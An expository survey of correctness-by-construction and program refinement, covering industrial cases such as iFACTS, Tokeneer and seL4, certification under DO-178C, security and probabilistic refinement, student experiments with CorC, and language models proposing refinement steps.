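### iFACTS: air traffic control

iFACTS helps controllers at NATS, the UK's air traffic service, to predict where aircraft will come too close to each other. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, gives figures for a version in operational use. It has 250,000 lines of SPARK and 152,927 proof obligations. The tools proved 98.76% of these without help, leaving about 1,900 that needed an extra lemma or a manual review.

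A complete proof took three hours, and repeating it after a small change took about 15 minutes, so developers ran the proof before submitting each change. Proof became part of writing the code, although nobody had derived the code by refinement.

The proof shows that the program has no run-time errors, but all these obligations could still hold if the program predicted an aircraft's position from the wrong formula. Chapman helped to develop SPARK and these are his own figures, but they are counts that a tool reports directly, so they involve little judgement.

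### Tokeneer: a controlled experiment

The NSA commissioned Tokeneer to find out whether the Praxis process could meet a high level of the Common Criteria security standard at a reasonable cost. A visitor presents a smartcard and a fingerprint, and the door opens if both are valid. The requirements assumed that every user had security clearance and would not deliberately attack the system, so the project tested protection against accidents more than against intruders.

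Three people worked part-time for a year, 260 person-days in total, and wrote 9,939 lines of Ada for the core system. Praxis recorded the effort and calculated a productivity of 38 lines per person-day. Counting lines overstates productivity here. For example, the program fills a list of 17 log-file names one entry at a time, where a short loop would do.

Another company, SPRE, tested the core's reliability by simulating a year of use in about two weeks. It concluded with 90% confidence that reliability exceeded 0.9999 under the conditions it had defined. The only two failures that counted were omissions from the user manual. Barnes and colleagues therefore reported zero defects in 2006, though they warned that no test could prove there were none.

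*Tokeneer*, a page by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, now reports four defects since delivery, or 0.4 per thousand lines. *Correctness by Construction*, on the website of Anthony Hall, who developed the process with colleagues at Praxis, claims fewer than 0.1 per thousand. The comparison is a little unfair to Tokeneer, because the NSA published the whole project in 2008 and researchers then examined it far more closely than most commercial software.

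Wallenburg (2017), in *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK*, shows an error in the original release that extensive testing had missed. The program reads a duration, multiplies it by 10 and then checks that the result is within the permitted range, but the multiplication can overflow before the check. If the largest integer is 2,147,483,647, for example, a duration of 300,000,000 is too large to multiply by 10. The program should have compared the duration with a tenth of the limit.

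AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes work on a version of Tokeneer translated into a newer edition of SPARK. Changes to the code and contracts reduced the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39. "Fully verified" is generous, since an engineer had to justify each of the 39 in writing. The tools could now prove that every log file except the current one holds 1,024 entries, an invariant the original team had argued by hand. They also detected all four security flaws that AdaCore planted in the code, but AdaCore chose the flaws itself, so this does not show how often the tools would miss one.

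### Rockets, satellites and landing gear

There is much less evidence on strict refinement in aerospace. Lecomte lists the flight software of the Ariane 5 rocket among the uses of Event-B, but gives no size, cost or result. He also writes of *verifying* the software, which suggests that the model came after the code, so this entry is not evidence that anyone built the software by refinement.

The European project DEPLOY, which ran from 2008 to 2012, introduced Event-B at companies in several industries. One of them, Space Systems Finland, used it to develop part of the on-board software for BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury. The engineers had serious difficulty because Event-B had no way to divide a model into modules, and each refinement made the single model larger. Researchers in the project therefore added modules to the method so that teams could develop parts separately.

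A second DEPLOY study covered a satellite's attitude and orbit control system, which keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction. Such a system has many modes, each of which requires certain units to be working. An invariant might state that the scientific instrument is on whenever the satellite is in science mode. The researchers judged that refinement scaled to this system, but they had designed the technique themselves.

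In 2014, the ABZ conference, which covers B, Z and related methods, set a common task based on an aircraft's landing gear. When the pilot moves a handle, the software must open three doors, extend three sets of wheels and close the doors again. One requirement is that the wheels may move only when all three doors are locked open. In Event-B this becomes an invariant, and the modeller uses failed proofs to find the guards, as in the example of the cars on the bridge.

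Another requirement is that the whole sequence finish within 15 seconds. Event-B has no built-in clock, so modellers had to add time as a variable and write events that advance it. Other teams used abstract state machines or model checkers designed for timed systems. The task let researchers compare methods on the same problem, but it was a simplified exercise and did not produce software for an aircraft.

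### What certification accepts

Civil aircraft software follows the standard DO-178, which grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that level A requires. Amey points out that developers often claim less than one failure in a billion flying hours, which is more than 114,000 years.

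The current version, DO-178C, appeared in 2011 together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. Under DO-333, a proof may replace reviews and tests of the requirements it covers. Suppose a function must keep a rudder command between −20 and 20 degrees. A developer could test it with selected inputs or prove the limit for all of them. To get credit for the proof, the developer must provide several kinds of evidence:

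- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true.
- Every assumption is written down and justified.
- The compiled program keeps the property, if the proof was about source code.

Tests also reveal code that no requirement explains, because no test reaches that code. A developer who omits the tests has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unexplained code or data flow. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about source code does not cover timing or a faulty sensor connection.

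A separate document, DO-330, covers the tools. A code generator can introduce errors, so at level A it needs the strictest of five qualification levels if nobody checks its output. A prover needs only one of the two lowest levels because it can miss errors but not introduce them.

Even before DO-333, Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on software for the A380. Its engineers proved that C functions met their contracts, an approach closer to SPARK than to B. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes another use of proof without refinement from specification to code. NASA paid for researchers at SRI International to work with Rockwell Collins on applying the prover PVS to an aircraft processor with 500,000 transistors.

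### Why railways went further

One of several documented reasons for the difference is that flight software often uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, while train-control programs can use whole numbers. An early version of the new SPARK prover treated floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. AdaCore reports that the space company Astrium objected because a property could be proved and still fail in the running program. The developers agreed to look into modelling the rounding.

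Existing code is another reason, as Dross and colleagues explain that projects often keep libraries that are already qualified and draw a boundary around the part they write in SPARK. They also say that established industrial processes change slowly, particularly when early adopters cannot tell what a method will cost. The structure of the software matters too. King and colleagues doubted that they could have proved as much if SHOLIS had been heavily distributed over several computers.

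The customer's demands also differed. RATP required B or an equivalent method in its contracts, and the defence standard for SHOLIS required formal methods, whereas DO-333 only permits them.

Other explanations are plausible but remain conjecture. An autopilot follows equations of continuous motion, whereas B and Event-B describe separate steps, and researchers were still working on refinement for systems that combine the two in 2026. A train can usually stop when something goes wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so doing nothing is rarely safe. The rules for tools may also have contributed, since they make it easier to check handwritten code than to trust a code generator.

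The need for expertise may be less of a barrier than it was, at least for SPARK. Dross and colleagues report on two groups at the defence company Thales that tried SPARK in 2016 and 2017. One had two days of training and 20 days of consulting, and the other taught itself with online support. Both wrote contracts and proved critical properties, although AdaCore, which develops SPARK, took part in the study. SPARK has since gained restricted support for pointers, and the chip maker Nvidia now uses it for critical software.

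*Formal verification* (White, Matthews and Chapman, 2017), written after two decades of using formal methods at Altran, still described the methods' impact as confined to an industrial niche. All the project figures above date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show whether that niche had grown by 2026.

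## Properties that refinement can lose

Each refinement step preserves only what a specification can express, much as a proof about an aircraft's source code does not cover timing or a faulty sensor. *Refinement orders for quantum programs* (Feng and Zhou, 2025) compares several kinds of specification for quantum programs. Some steps count as refinements when specifications can state only yes-or-no properties, but fail when specifications can also state quantities.

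*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) points out that refinement depends only on a program's inputs and outputs. Any program that sorts correctly therefore refines "sort these values", regardless of its speed, its memory use or what else it reveals.

### A refinement that leaks a secret

Suppose h is a secret bit and l is a public one, and the specification sets l to 0 or 1 but leaves the choice open. The program l := h is a valid refinement because any postcondition that the specification guarantees must hold for both values of l, including the one equal to h. But the program reveals h to anyone who reads l.

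| h | l | Under the specification | Under l := h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | possible | possible |

Refinement requires only that every run of l := h is also a run of the specification, and this holds. But secrecy depends on the whole set of runs. An observer who sees l = 1 remains unsure about h only if l = 1 can occur both with h = 0 and with h = 1. The refinement removes the run with l = 1 and h = 0, so the observer can infer h. A property such as "l is 0 or 1" applies to each run separately, so removing runs cannot break it.

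Jeremy Jacob showed in 1989 that a correct refinement can lose the security properties of its specification, a problem researchers now call the *refinement paradox*. John McLean later explained it in general terms by treating secrecy as a property of sets of runs. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) cites Jacob's result in its discussion of the paradox.

Jaeger and Hardin show how a malicious developer could exploit the paradox in B. Their specification has a single operation, which returns true or false. The refinement copies a private key into a hidden variable. Each call returns true if the variable is even and false if it is odd, then halves it and drops the remainder. For the key 6, the first three calls return true, false and false. If true stands for 0 and false for 1, these are the binary digits of 6 in reverse order. All the proof obligations hold, because the specification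 allows either answer on every call.

In another of their examples, a login system may list its accounts in any order. The refined version uses ascending order if the administrator's password is less than a guess chosen by the attacker, and descending order otherwise. If the password were a number below one million, the attacker could find it within 20 calls.

Requiring ascending order would close this channel. However, the program could still answer faster for some passwords than for others, since refinement does not account for time. Jaeger and Hardin therefore recommend a separate analysis of which data can influence each result.

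### Tracking what an observer knows

Morgan's repair changes the refinement order. Along with h, the model tracks a *shadow*, the set of values that h could still have as far as the observer can tell. A refinement may enlarge this set but not shrink it. In the example, the specification leaves the shadow at {0, 1}, whichever value l receives. After l := h, an observer who sees l = 1 can narrow the shadow to {1}, so l := h no longer counts as a refinement. The program l := 0 leaves the shadow unchanged and is still allowed.

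In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller (2024) formalised the shadow in Isabelle. He related it to *noninterference*, the older requirement that secret data not affect what an unauthorised observer sees, and used the connection to find conditions under which a refinement is secure.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires refinement to preserve two conditions that together imply noninterference. Roughly, the first is that an action can change what an observer sees only if it is permitted to influence that observer. The second is that if two states look the same to an observer, the same action leads to states that also look the same. The program l := h violates the second condition, because the states with h = 0 and h = 1 look the same before it runs and different afterwards. Both conditions concern single steps,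 so developers can prove them much as they prove an invariant.

### Fair coins and open choices

A specification that allows "heads or tails" also allows a program that always produces heads. As *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language* (2022) illustrates, a nondeterministic assignment gives less information than a probabilistic one. Specifying a fair coin therefore requires a separate construct.

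McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, use a language with both kinds of choice. The statement S p⊕ T runs S with probability p and T otherwise, while S ⊓ T leaves the choice open. Their calculus replaces conditions with numbers. A postcondition R counts as 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false, so its expected value is the probability that R will hold. The two rules for choice are:

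wp(S p⊕ T, R) = p · wp(S, R) + (1 − p) · wp(T, R)

wp(S ⊓ T, R) = the smaller of wp(S, R) and wp(T, R)

The second rule assumes the worst case. *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence* (2010) attributes the open choice to a "minimal-seeking demon". T refines S if wp(T, R) is at least wp(S, R) for every R. A fair coin gives 1/2 for tails and a program that always produces heads gives 0, so the program does not refine the coin. An open choice gives 0 for both heads and tails, so the coin and the program both refine it.

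McIver and Morgan illustrate the rules with a program that sets two coins, c1 and c2. What probability of a match can the program guarantee?

```
c1 := H  p⊕  c1 := T;
c2 := H  ⊓  c2 := T
```

The calculation again works backwards. Just before the second line, choosing H or T produces a match only if the choice equals c1, so one of the two choices always has probability 0 of matching. The calculation takes the smaller probability, so the program guarantees no positive probability of a match.

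Swapping the two lines puts the coin flip last. The flip then matches c2 with probability p if c2 is H and 1 − p if c2 is T, so the guaranteed probability of a match is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

| How the program sets the coins | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip c1, then choose c2 freely | 0 | 0 |
| Choose c2 freely, then flip c1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Flip c1, then flip a fair coin for c2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

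In the first row, the choice of c2 may depend on c1, just as the choice of l could depend on h.

Refinement can then produce probabilistic programs step by step. McIver and Morgan derive one that uses only fair coin flips to return 1 with any given probability p, and 0 otherwise:

```
x := p;
do 0 < x < 1 →
    if x ≤ 1/2 → q, r := 0, 2·x
    [] x ≥ 1/2 → q, r := 2·x − 1, 1
    fi;
    x := q  1/2⊕  x := r
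od
```

For p = 1/3, the first flip changes x to 0 or 2/3. From 2/3, the next flip changes it to 1/3 or 1. The average of q and r always equals x, so the expected value of x remains p. When the loop stops, x is 0 or 1, so the probability that it is 1 equals its expected value, p.

A run could last for any number of flips, but each flip ends the loop with a probability of at least 1/2, so the probability of running forever is zero. On average, the program needs at most two flips, whatever the value of p. In such loops the variant need not fall on every iteration, as long as it has an upper limit and each iteration has at least some fixed chance of lowering it.

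Testing is a poor substitute for this kind of proof. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, so an unlikely run does not show that the program is wrong.

### Time and intermediate states

The square root derivation showed that the laws allow a search that takes 1,001 steps as well as one that takes 20. They can also fail to constrain what happens while an operation is running. Jaeger and Hardin describe an airlock whose invariant is that its two doors are never both open. The operation for the first door opens it only if the second is locked. A malicious refinement opens the first door, then opens the second, waits, and locks the second again before the operation ends.

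B's proof obligations compare the states before and after an operation, and the invariant holds in both. During the operation, both doors are open. To rule this out, the developer has to model the intermediate states, for example by making each door movement a separate event.

### Retrenchment

Exact refinement is sometimes impossible because a computer cannot represent the abstract data exactly. Suppose a machine stores three decimal places, so that 1/3 becomes 0.333. A gluing invariant that requires equality fails at once. One that allows an error of 0.001 still holds after three additions of 1/3, which give 0.999 instead of 1, but fails after the fourth, when the error is about 0.0013. A specification can allow for rounding, but someone must then work out how large the accumulated error can become.

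Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, propose a weaker relation for such cases. *Retrenchment* adds two conditions to forward simulation. The *within* relation limits the cases to compare, and the *concession* describes how the result may deviate. With R as the gluing invariant, and AO and CO as the abstract and concrete operations, the obligation is roughly

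R ∧ within ∧ CO ⇒ (∃A′ · AO ∧ (R′ ∨ concession)).

For the thirds, the concession could be that the error grows by at most 0.0004 per addition. *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step* (2011) uses retrenchment for the larger step from a continuous model of a physical system to a discrete one.

Banach and colleagues give the example of an unbounded collection of numbers implemented as a queue that holds ten. If a user adds an eleventh number, the abstract collection grows to 11, while the queue returns FULL and enters an overflow state. The gluing invariant no longer holds, and the concession describes this outcome. If a user tries to remove a number from an empty queue, the queue returns EMPTY. The abstract version has no corresponding step, so the within relation excludes this case.

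One could instead put the limit of ten into the specification, but Banach and colleagues note that customers may refuse to change a specification that is also used for certification, and that one specification may have to cover two products with different limits.

The Mondex purse had a similar gap, since its proof used transaction numbers without an upper limit. *Retrenching the Purse*, by Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, adds a model in which the numbers are finite and a purse blocks itself when they run out. The concession describes the blocked purse. To estimate when this could happen, the paper assumes 100 transactions a day, each of which raises the number by about 10. At that rate, a 16-bit number would last about two months. The paper estimates that a 32-bit number would last about 4,000 years, with the annual increase rounded up to a million.

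This flexibility weakens the guarantee considerably. If the within relation is always false, the obligation holds for any two models. If the concession is always true, the obligation requires only that the abstract operation have some step, whatever its result. Even with a sensible concession, the models can stop corresponding. After an overflow, the queue resets to empty while the abstract collection still contains 11 numbers, so the proof no longer relates their next steps.

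Banach and colleagues admit that the usual step-by-step argument is "gravely wounded", and that people must judge each retrenchment in its application. A safety property of the abstract model therefore needs a new argument before anyone can rely on it in the concrete model. Unlike a proof about an idealised model, retrenchment still makes explicit how the concrete model deviates from the abstract one.

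### Relative correctness

*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which every version is a program that can run, but only the last has to be correct. The *competence domain* of a program is the set of starting states from which it meets the specification. For deterministic programs, a new version is *more correct* than the old one if its competence domain contains the old one's.

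Their programs for the rounded-down square root of n start with one that always aborts. The second always returns 0, which is right only when n is 0. The third is right for all perfect squares, and the fourth is right for every n. On 4,000 random inputs, the second, third and fourth programs succeeded in about 0%, 10% and 100% of cases. A program that breaks text into lines took five steps from the aborting program, with success rates of 4%, 9%, 10%, 90% and 100% after each step.

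A team can stop early and still have something useful, whereas a half-finished refinement may not run. But if the team stops when the program is correct for 90% of inputs, the program is still wrong for the rest, and its success rate depends on which inputs users enter. The definition also doesn't cover how the program behaves outside the competence domain. A new version could be right more often and yet do more harm when it is wrong, for example by returning a false answer where the old version aborted.

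Benabdelali and colleagues acknowledge two further drawbacks. A small gain in correctness may require rewriting much of the program, and much of the new code must be verified afresh at each step. They argue for the method because most software work consists of repairing and adapting existing programs, where refinement is less useful. They do not claim that their method is better than refinement for new programs.

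### Wrong specifications

Refinement carries a mistake in the specification into the code. A well-known example is the database of people in Abrial's book on B. Each new person must have a father and a mother, but the database starts empty, so no one can ever add the first person. The proof of this operation covers only what happens when its precondition holds, so it does not show that users can never satisfy the precondition.

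*Animation*, which runs a specification step by step, would expose this mistake almost immediately, because the tool would offer no way to add anyone. A model checker can search many more states, within the finite limits described earlier. For a rule "if P, then Q", some tools also add an obligation to prove that P can be true, which catches rules that hold only because they never apply.

Contradictions are more dangerous because they make every obligation provable. Jaeger and Hardin give a B machine whose variable must equal both 0 and 1, and most B tools report it as "100% proven". Implementing the machine would reveal the problem, but some levels of security certification require only a formal policy, so developers may never write a formal implementation. Jaeger and Hardin suggest writing at least a dummy implementation.

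None of these checks can determine whether a consistent specification is the one the customer wanted. That takes review by people who know the application, and review can fail too, as it did with the contradictory clock model for train software. Tests help only if they are derived independently of the specification, because a program built from a wrong specification will pass tests derived from it.

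### Broken assumptions

A correct specification may still assume too much about its surroundings. Jaeger and Hardin specify an operation that reads a file if the user has permission, with the precondition that the file exists. Calls from other B modules must satisfy this precondition, but calls from hand-written code can violate it. When a missing file is requested, their malicious refinement stores a secret in a new file that only an invented user can read. Replacing the precondition with a test inside the operation prevents this, because the program must then follow the specification in every case.

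Mondex is a real case of a proved design that departs from its abstract model. If someone checks a purse's balance at a certain point during a transfer, the result can differ from the abstract model's, because the two models decide the outcome of the transfer at different times. Banach and colleagues explain that the proof avoided the problem with a modelling trick, comparing balances through finalisation at the end of a run rather than through the enquiry a cardholder would use. The mismatch was known and involved no loss of money, but the theorem does not cover what a cardholder may see during a payment.

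Reviewers can look for such gaps if the developers list every assumption they made and every feature they left out of the model. Testers can try to break each assumption on the finished product, for example by cutting the power during a transfer or requesting a file that does not exist. They can also find unlisted assumptions, because the tests involve real hardware and users.

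## Building with proof compared with proving afterwards

A wrong specification misleads programmers whether they derive code from it or write the code first and prove it afterwards. The two methods may still differ in how many mistakes programmers make, how soon they find them and how much work the proof takes. Supporters of correctness by construction claim an advantage on all three.

### Arguments for constructing with proof

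One argument for proving a program while building it is that failed proofs are easier to diagnose. Runge's *Correctness-by-Construction for Correct and Secure Software Systems* (2023) lists three reasons why verifying a finished program may fail: the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or unsuitable, or the prover failed to find a proof. It is often hard to tell which. A developer who proves each step before taking the next has only one new statement to suspect when a proof fails.

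This advantage is a matter of degree, because tools that verify finished code also split the proof into parts. Hoare's division program existed before its proof, and the proof still had four separate obligations. If the program's guard were y < r instead of y ≤ r, only the obligation for the end of the loop would fail, which already points to the guard.

The two approaches differ more clearly in when they catch mistakes. In the square root derivation, the wrong starting value q = n fails at step 4, before the loop exists. Someone who verifies afterwards finds the same mistake only once the whole program exists, perhaps along with other code that relies on it.

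Loops give another reason to develop the proof with the program. Dijkstra chose the invariant of his gcd program first and calculated the guards from it. Someone given only a finished loop has to work out an invariant from the code, which can be difficult if the author never had one in mind.

### Arguments against it

A derivation depends on the specification at every step, so when the specification changes, how much work can be kept depends on the change. If a customer wants the square root rounded to the nearest whole number instead of down, the developer can keep the proved loop and add one statement that increases r by 1 if n > r² + r. If the customer wants real numbers, almost none of the derivation can be reused. A proof written afterwards needs repair too, but a team that waits until the requirements settle to write the proof has less to repair.

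Much important software also already exists. It is too late to derive it, so the choice is between verifying it and rewriting it. RATP faced this choice with SACEM, and later with software from suppliers who did not use B.

Programmers often write code to find out what they want, but Dijkstra's approach requires them to state the postcondition before they write the code. This is easy for a square root and hard for a new user interface.

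Finally, the rules can be tedious. In *Traits for Correct-by-Construction Programming*, Runge, Potanin and colleagues (2022) point out that every new statement needs another rule application, and that the rules extend the programming language and so need their own tools. They propose using *traits* instead, which are collections of methods that a programmer can combine. A method may call another that has a contract but no code yet. A later trait supplies the code, and combining the traits requires checking that the new method's contract is at least as strong as the old one's. Developers can make the steps as large as they like, and at one extreme they leave no method unfinished and verify the code afterwards.

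### CorC and the textbook behind it

Derrick Kourie and Bruce Watson's textbook *The Correctness-by-Construction Approach to Programming* (2012) teaches refinement to programmers without much background in formal methods. Its method has the same theoretical basis as Morgan's calculus but only eight rules. Six correspond to laws described earlier, and the other two introduce a method call and a statement that does nothing.

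Runge and colleagues built CorC, an open-source editor for this method. The developer writes conditions and Java statements, and CorC passes each rule's side condition to KeY, a prover for Java programs. One of Runge's examples searches an array a for a value x, starting from the end:

1. The postcondition is that if i ≥ 0, then a[i] = x.
2. The sequence rule splits the task in two. The condition in between is that x does not occur after position i, and that i is at least −1 and less than the length of the array.
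3. The first part becomes i := length − 1.
4. The second part becomes a loop that runs while i ≥ 0 and a[i] ≠ x. Its invariant is the condition from step 2, and its variant is i + 1.
5. The loop body becomes i := i − 1.

For the array 7, 4, 9, 2 and x = 4, i takes the values 3, 2 and 1. CorC displays the steps as a tree, with a green border around each proved step and a red one where a proof failed. If the developer started with i := length, the border around step 3 would turn red, because i would not be less than the length. CorC also tracks which steps need a new proof after a change.

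The postcondition in this example is weaker than it looks, because the single assignment i := −1 satisfies it for every array. CorC should therefore accept that program as well.

Runge compared the effort of verifying programs in CorC with that of verifying finished Java code in KeY. For eight algorithms from the textbook, verification took significantly less time in CorC. For 40 methods from three larger case studies, there was no clear difference in effort, but CorC verified all 40 and KeY alone verified only 34. Runge attributes the six extra methods to the smaller proofs and the additional conditions that CorC requires. The comparison does not separate these two causes, and someone verifying finished code could also write additional conditions.

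### Two experiments with students

In *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (2020), Runge, Thüm and colleagues tested the claim on ten students from a software quality course in Braunschweig. Six of them had worked as programmers in industry for three to seven years. Each student solved one of two tasks in CorC and the other in ordinary Java with KeY. One task was to find the position of the largest number in an array, and the other was to divide two numbers with remainder without using the built-in operations. The students received the precondition and postcondition and had 30 minutes per task.

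A second experiment, which Runge reports in the thesis, repeated the comparison with 13 students after an online version of the course. The table shows how many programs had defects in the code:

| Code | KeY, first study | CorC, first study | KeY, second study | CorC, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Minor defects | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Major defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
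| Incomplete | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Across the studies, 17 of 23 programs written for KeY had no defects, compared with 6 of 23 in CorC. In the first study, however, the students fully verified three programs in CorC and two with KeY. The other six correct KeY programs in that study remained unproved, mostly because their loop invariants were wrong or too weak.

Runge and colleagues examined 347 saved versions of the programs from the first study. With KeY, most students wrote correct code first and then got stuck on the invariant. Some changed a correct program into another correct program up to ten times without realising that the code was not the problem. With CorC, students changed the code less but still worked by trial and error, and one turned a correct version into an incorrect one because a wrong invariant had made the proof fail.

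These results provide little evidence about experienced users. The students had learned both tools in their course but were used to writing code in a text editor, not CorC's graphical one. Runge attributes the unfinished programs in the second study to missed lectures and exercises. In the first study, the two groups accidentally had six and four members, so the tools were not evenly distributed across the tasks. Runge and colleagues recorded when students finished but did not publish a comparison of the times.

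The students still liked CorC. In the first study, five said they would use it for verification and four chose KeY. Most thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects, because it connects each failure to a statement. Those who preferred KeY liked its familiar language and editor. On a standard questionnaire, CorC scored significantly higher than KeY on two of six scales, stimulation (p = 0.046) and novelty (p = 0.027). A standard correction for six comparisons would require p-values below about 0.008, so even these differences may be due to chance. The second group also preferred CorC.

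### Smaller studies with experienced users

In *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2023), Runge, Bordis and colleagues tried to make the method less rigid by adding rules that let a developer insert a whole block of code with its own precondition and postcondition, such as a loop with most of its body, and prove it in one step. Five people who already knew CorC tested the new rules. Each had 30 minutes to solve one task with the rules and 30 minutes to solve another without them. The tasks were to find the largest number in a list and to sort a list that contains only 0, 1 and 2.

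All five participants solved both tasks correctly. They generally took longer with the block rules, which were new to them, but all considered the rules useful. Runge and colleagues also observed that effort rose drastically when someone had to change the specification partway through. This supports the first objection above, although five people are too few to measure the size of the effect.

*CbC through Successive Levels of Correctness Guarantees* (Runge, 2023) describes two more studies, each with five experts, on test reports and counterexamples in CorC. If a factorial program sets f to 0 when n is 0, for example, CorC reports that f must be 1. The experts debugged programs with and without these features.

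None of these three studies compared CorC with verification after the fact. *Scaling Correctness-by-Construction* (Bordis, 2025) extends CorC to classes and families of related programs, but still describes the method as mostly applied to isolated algorithms.

### seL4: refinement proved for handwritten C

The best-known proof of a large refinement concerns code that nobody derived with refinement laws. seL4 is an operating-system *kernel*, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved in Isabelle/HOL that its 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification. The proof connects three layers, which differ, for example, in how they choose the next thread to run:

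| Layer | Form | Choice of the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Logic in Isabelle/HOL | Any thread that is ready to run |
| Executable specification | Automatic translation of a prototype in the language Haskell | The first ready thread in the queue with the highest priority |
| Implementation | Handwritten C | The same search, with the queues stored as linked lists |

Each layer refines the one above it, and the proofs use forward simulation. The definition of S ⊑ T does not depend on which of the two came first, so a team can derive T from S, or write both and prove the relation afterwards. The Mondex team even worked out its abstract model from an existing design.

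seL4's developers designed the kernel with the proof in mind, so it is not a pure case of proving afterwards. The kernel runs with interrupts off most of the time, which avoids many interleavings, and its C code leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as pointers to local variables.

The errors that Klein and colleagues found fit the argument for early proof. Testing had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof of that code revealed another 144, including missing checks on user input and operations that temporarily broke an invariant. None of the 144 was a flaw in the underlying algorithm, because the earlier proof between the upper two layers had already exposed those flaws.

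The seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years to develop, and its proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods. Klein and colleagues, who built seL4, estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years with its proof, about twice the effort of ordinary development without one. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but adapting the proof took about a year of work. So proving afterwards does not avoid the work caused by changing specifications.

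The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the kernel's boot code and its cache management were correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed the compiler from this list for one version of the kernel by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

### Refinement in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and it supports both ways of working. A programmer can put a specification in one module and refine it in another:

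```
abstract module Spec {
  method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
    ensures m >= a && m >= b
    ensures m == a || m == b
}

module Impl refines Spec {
  method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int) {
    if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
  }
}
```

The method in Impl inherits the two postconditions, and Dafny proves that the method's code satisfies them. A refining module may add postconditions but not preconditions, because a new precondition would place more requirements on callers.

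Most Dafny programmers write ordinary methods with contracts and invariants, and change code and annotations until the verifier accepts them. Runge notes that programmers can also develop Dafny code in small refinement steps, as Ran Ettinger has described, but that no specialised tool supports this. Dafny once let a refining module fill gaps inside a method body, which is closer to Morgan's calculus, but the compiler now warns that this feature is deprecated.

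The verifier probably also makes strict refinement less necessary. It checks the program as the programmer types and marks any condition it cannot prove, so programmers get much of the early feedback without refinement rules. Annotation also works on existing code and lets programmers experiment before they settle on a specification.

### How far the claim holds

The evidence is most favourable to building with proof when it concerns finding errors. Students in both experiments valued feedback on single statements, and the seL4 team found the flaws in its algorithms by proving the design before the C code. These findings support proving early, but not necessarily deriving each statement with a rule.

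Knowing the invariant first makes the remaining steps easier, but someone still has to find it. Runge cites Back's experience with SOCOS, another tool for constructing programs with proof, whose users spent most of their time correcting incomplete or partly wrong invariants. The students using CorC had the same difficulty.

In these experiments, beginners wrote more correct code the ordinary way, so the results do not support the claim that construction leads to fewer defects. It is not known whether practice would reverse this.

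There is also no good evidence that building with proof costs less than proving afterwards. The manufacturer of Météor judged B cheaper than conventional development, and Praxis reported 38 lines of code per person-day on Tokeneer, but neither result comes from a comparison with proving afterwards. A fair test would need experienced teams to build the same substantial system both ways and then change its specification, and none of these studies did that.

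## Language models that carry out refinement steps

The hardest part of a refinement is usually guessing the invariant, the middle condition or the gluing invariant, because the laws only help to check whether a guess works. The students who used CorC got stuck at this point. A language model can quickly produce large numbers of guesses, although many are wrong. If a guess is wrong, the prover cannot discharge a resulting obligation, so the tool rejects the guess and the model has to try again. As with machine-written TLA+ proofs, wrong guesses waste time but cannot lead the tool to accept an incorrect program, as long as the laws and the prover are sound and nobody changes the specification along the way.

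### From specification to code with GPT-4

In 2024, Cai and colleagues built LLM4PR, which they believe is the first framework to combine language models with program refinement. GPT-4 chooses a law and fills in its blanks. The tool works out the new specifications and obligations, and passes the obligations to automatic provers through the interactive prover Coq. For a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q, the main laws divide the work like this:

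| Law | GPT-4 supplies | The tool then |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | a middle condition M | creates the specifications [P, M] and [M, Q] |
| Assignment | an expression E | checks that P implies Q with E in place of x |
| Alternation | a guard G | creates one specification for each branch |
| Iteration | a guard G | creates a specification for the loop body |

Their main example finds the square root of a real number N to within a tolerance e. The precondition is N ≥ 0 and e > 0. The postcondition is x² ≤ N < y² and y ≤ x + e, so the root lies between x and y, which are at most e apart.

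1. *Sequence.* The middle condition is x² ≤ N < y².
2. *Assignment.* GPT-4 proposes x = 0 and y = N + 1. The obligation is 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)², which follows from N ≥ 0.
3. *Iteration.* The loop runs while y > x + e, and the middle condition becomes its invariant.
4. *Alternation.* The two branches depend on whether the square of the midpoint (x + y)/2 is greater than N.
5. *Assignment.* If it is greater, y becomes the midpoint. Otherwise x does.

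For N = 2 and e = 0.5, the bounds start at 0 and 3, then move to 0 and 1.5, then 0.75 and 1.5, and finally 1.125 and 1.5.

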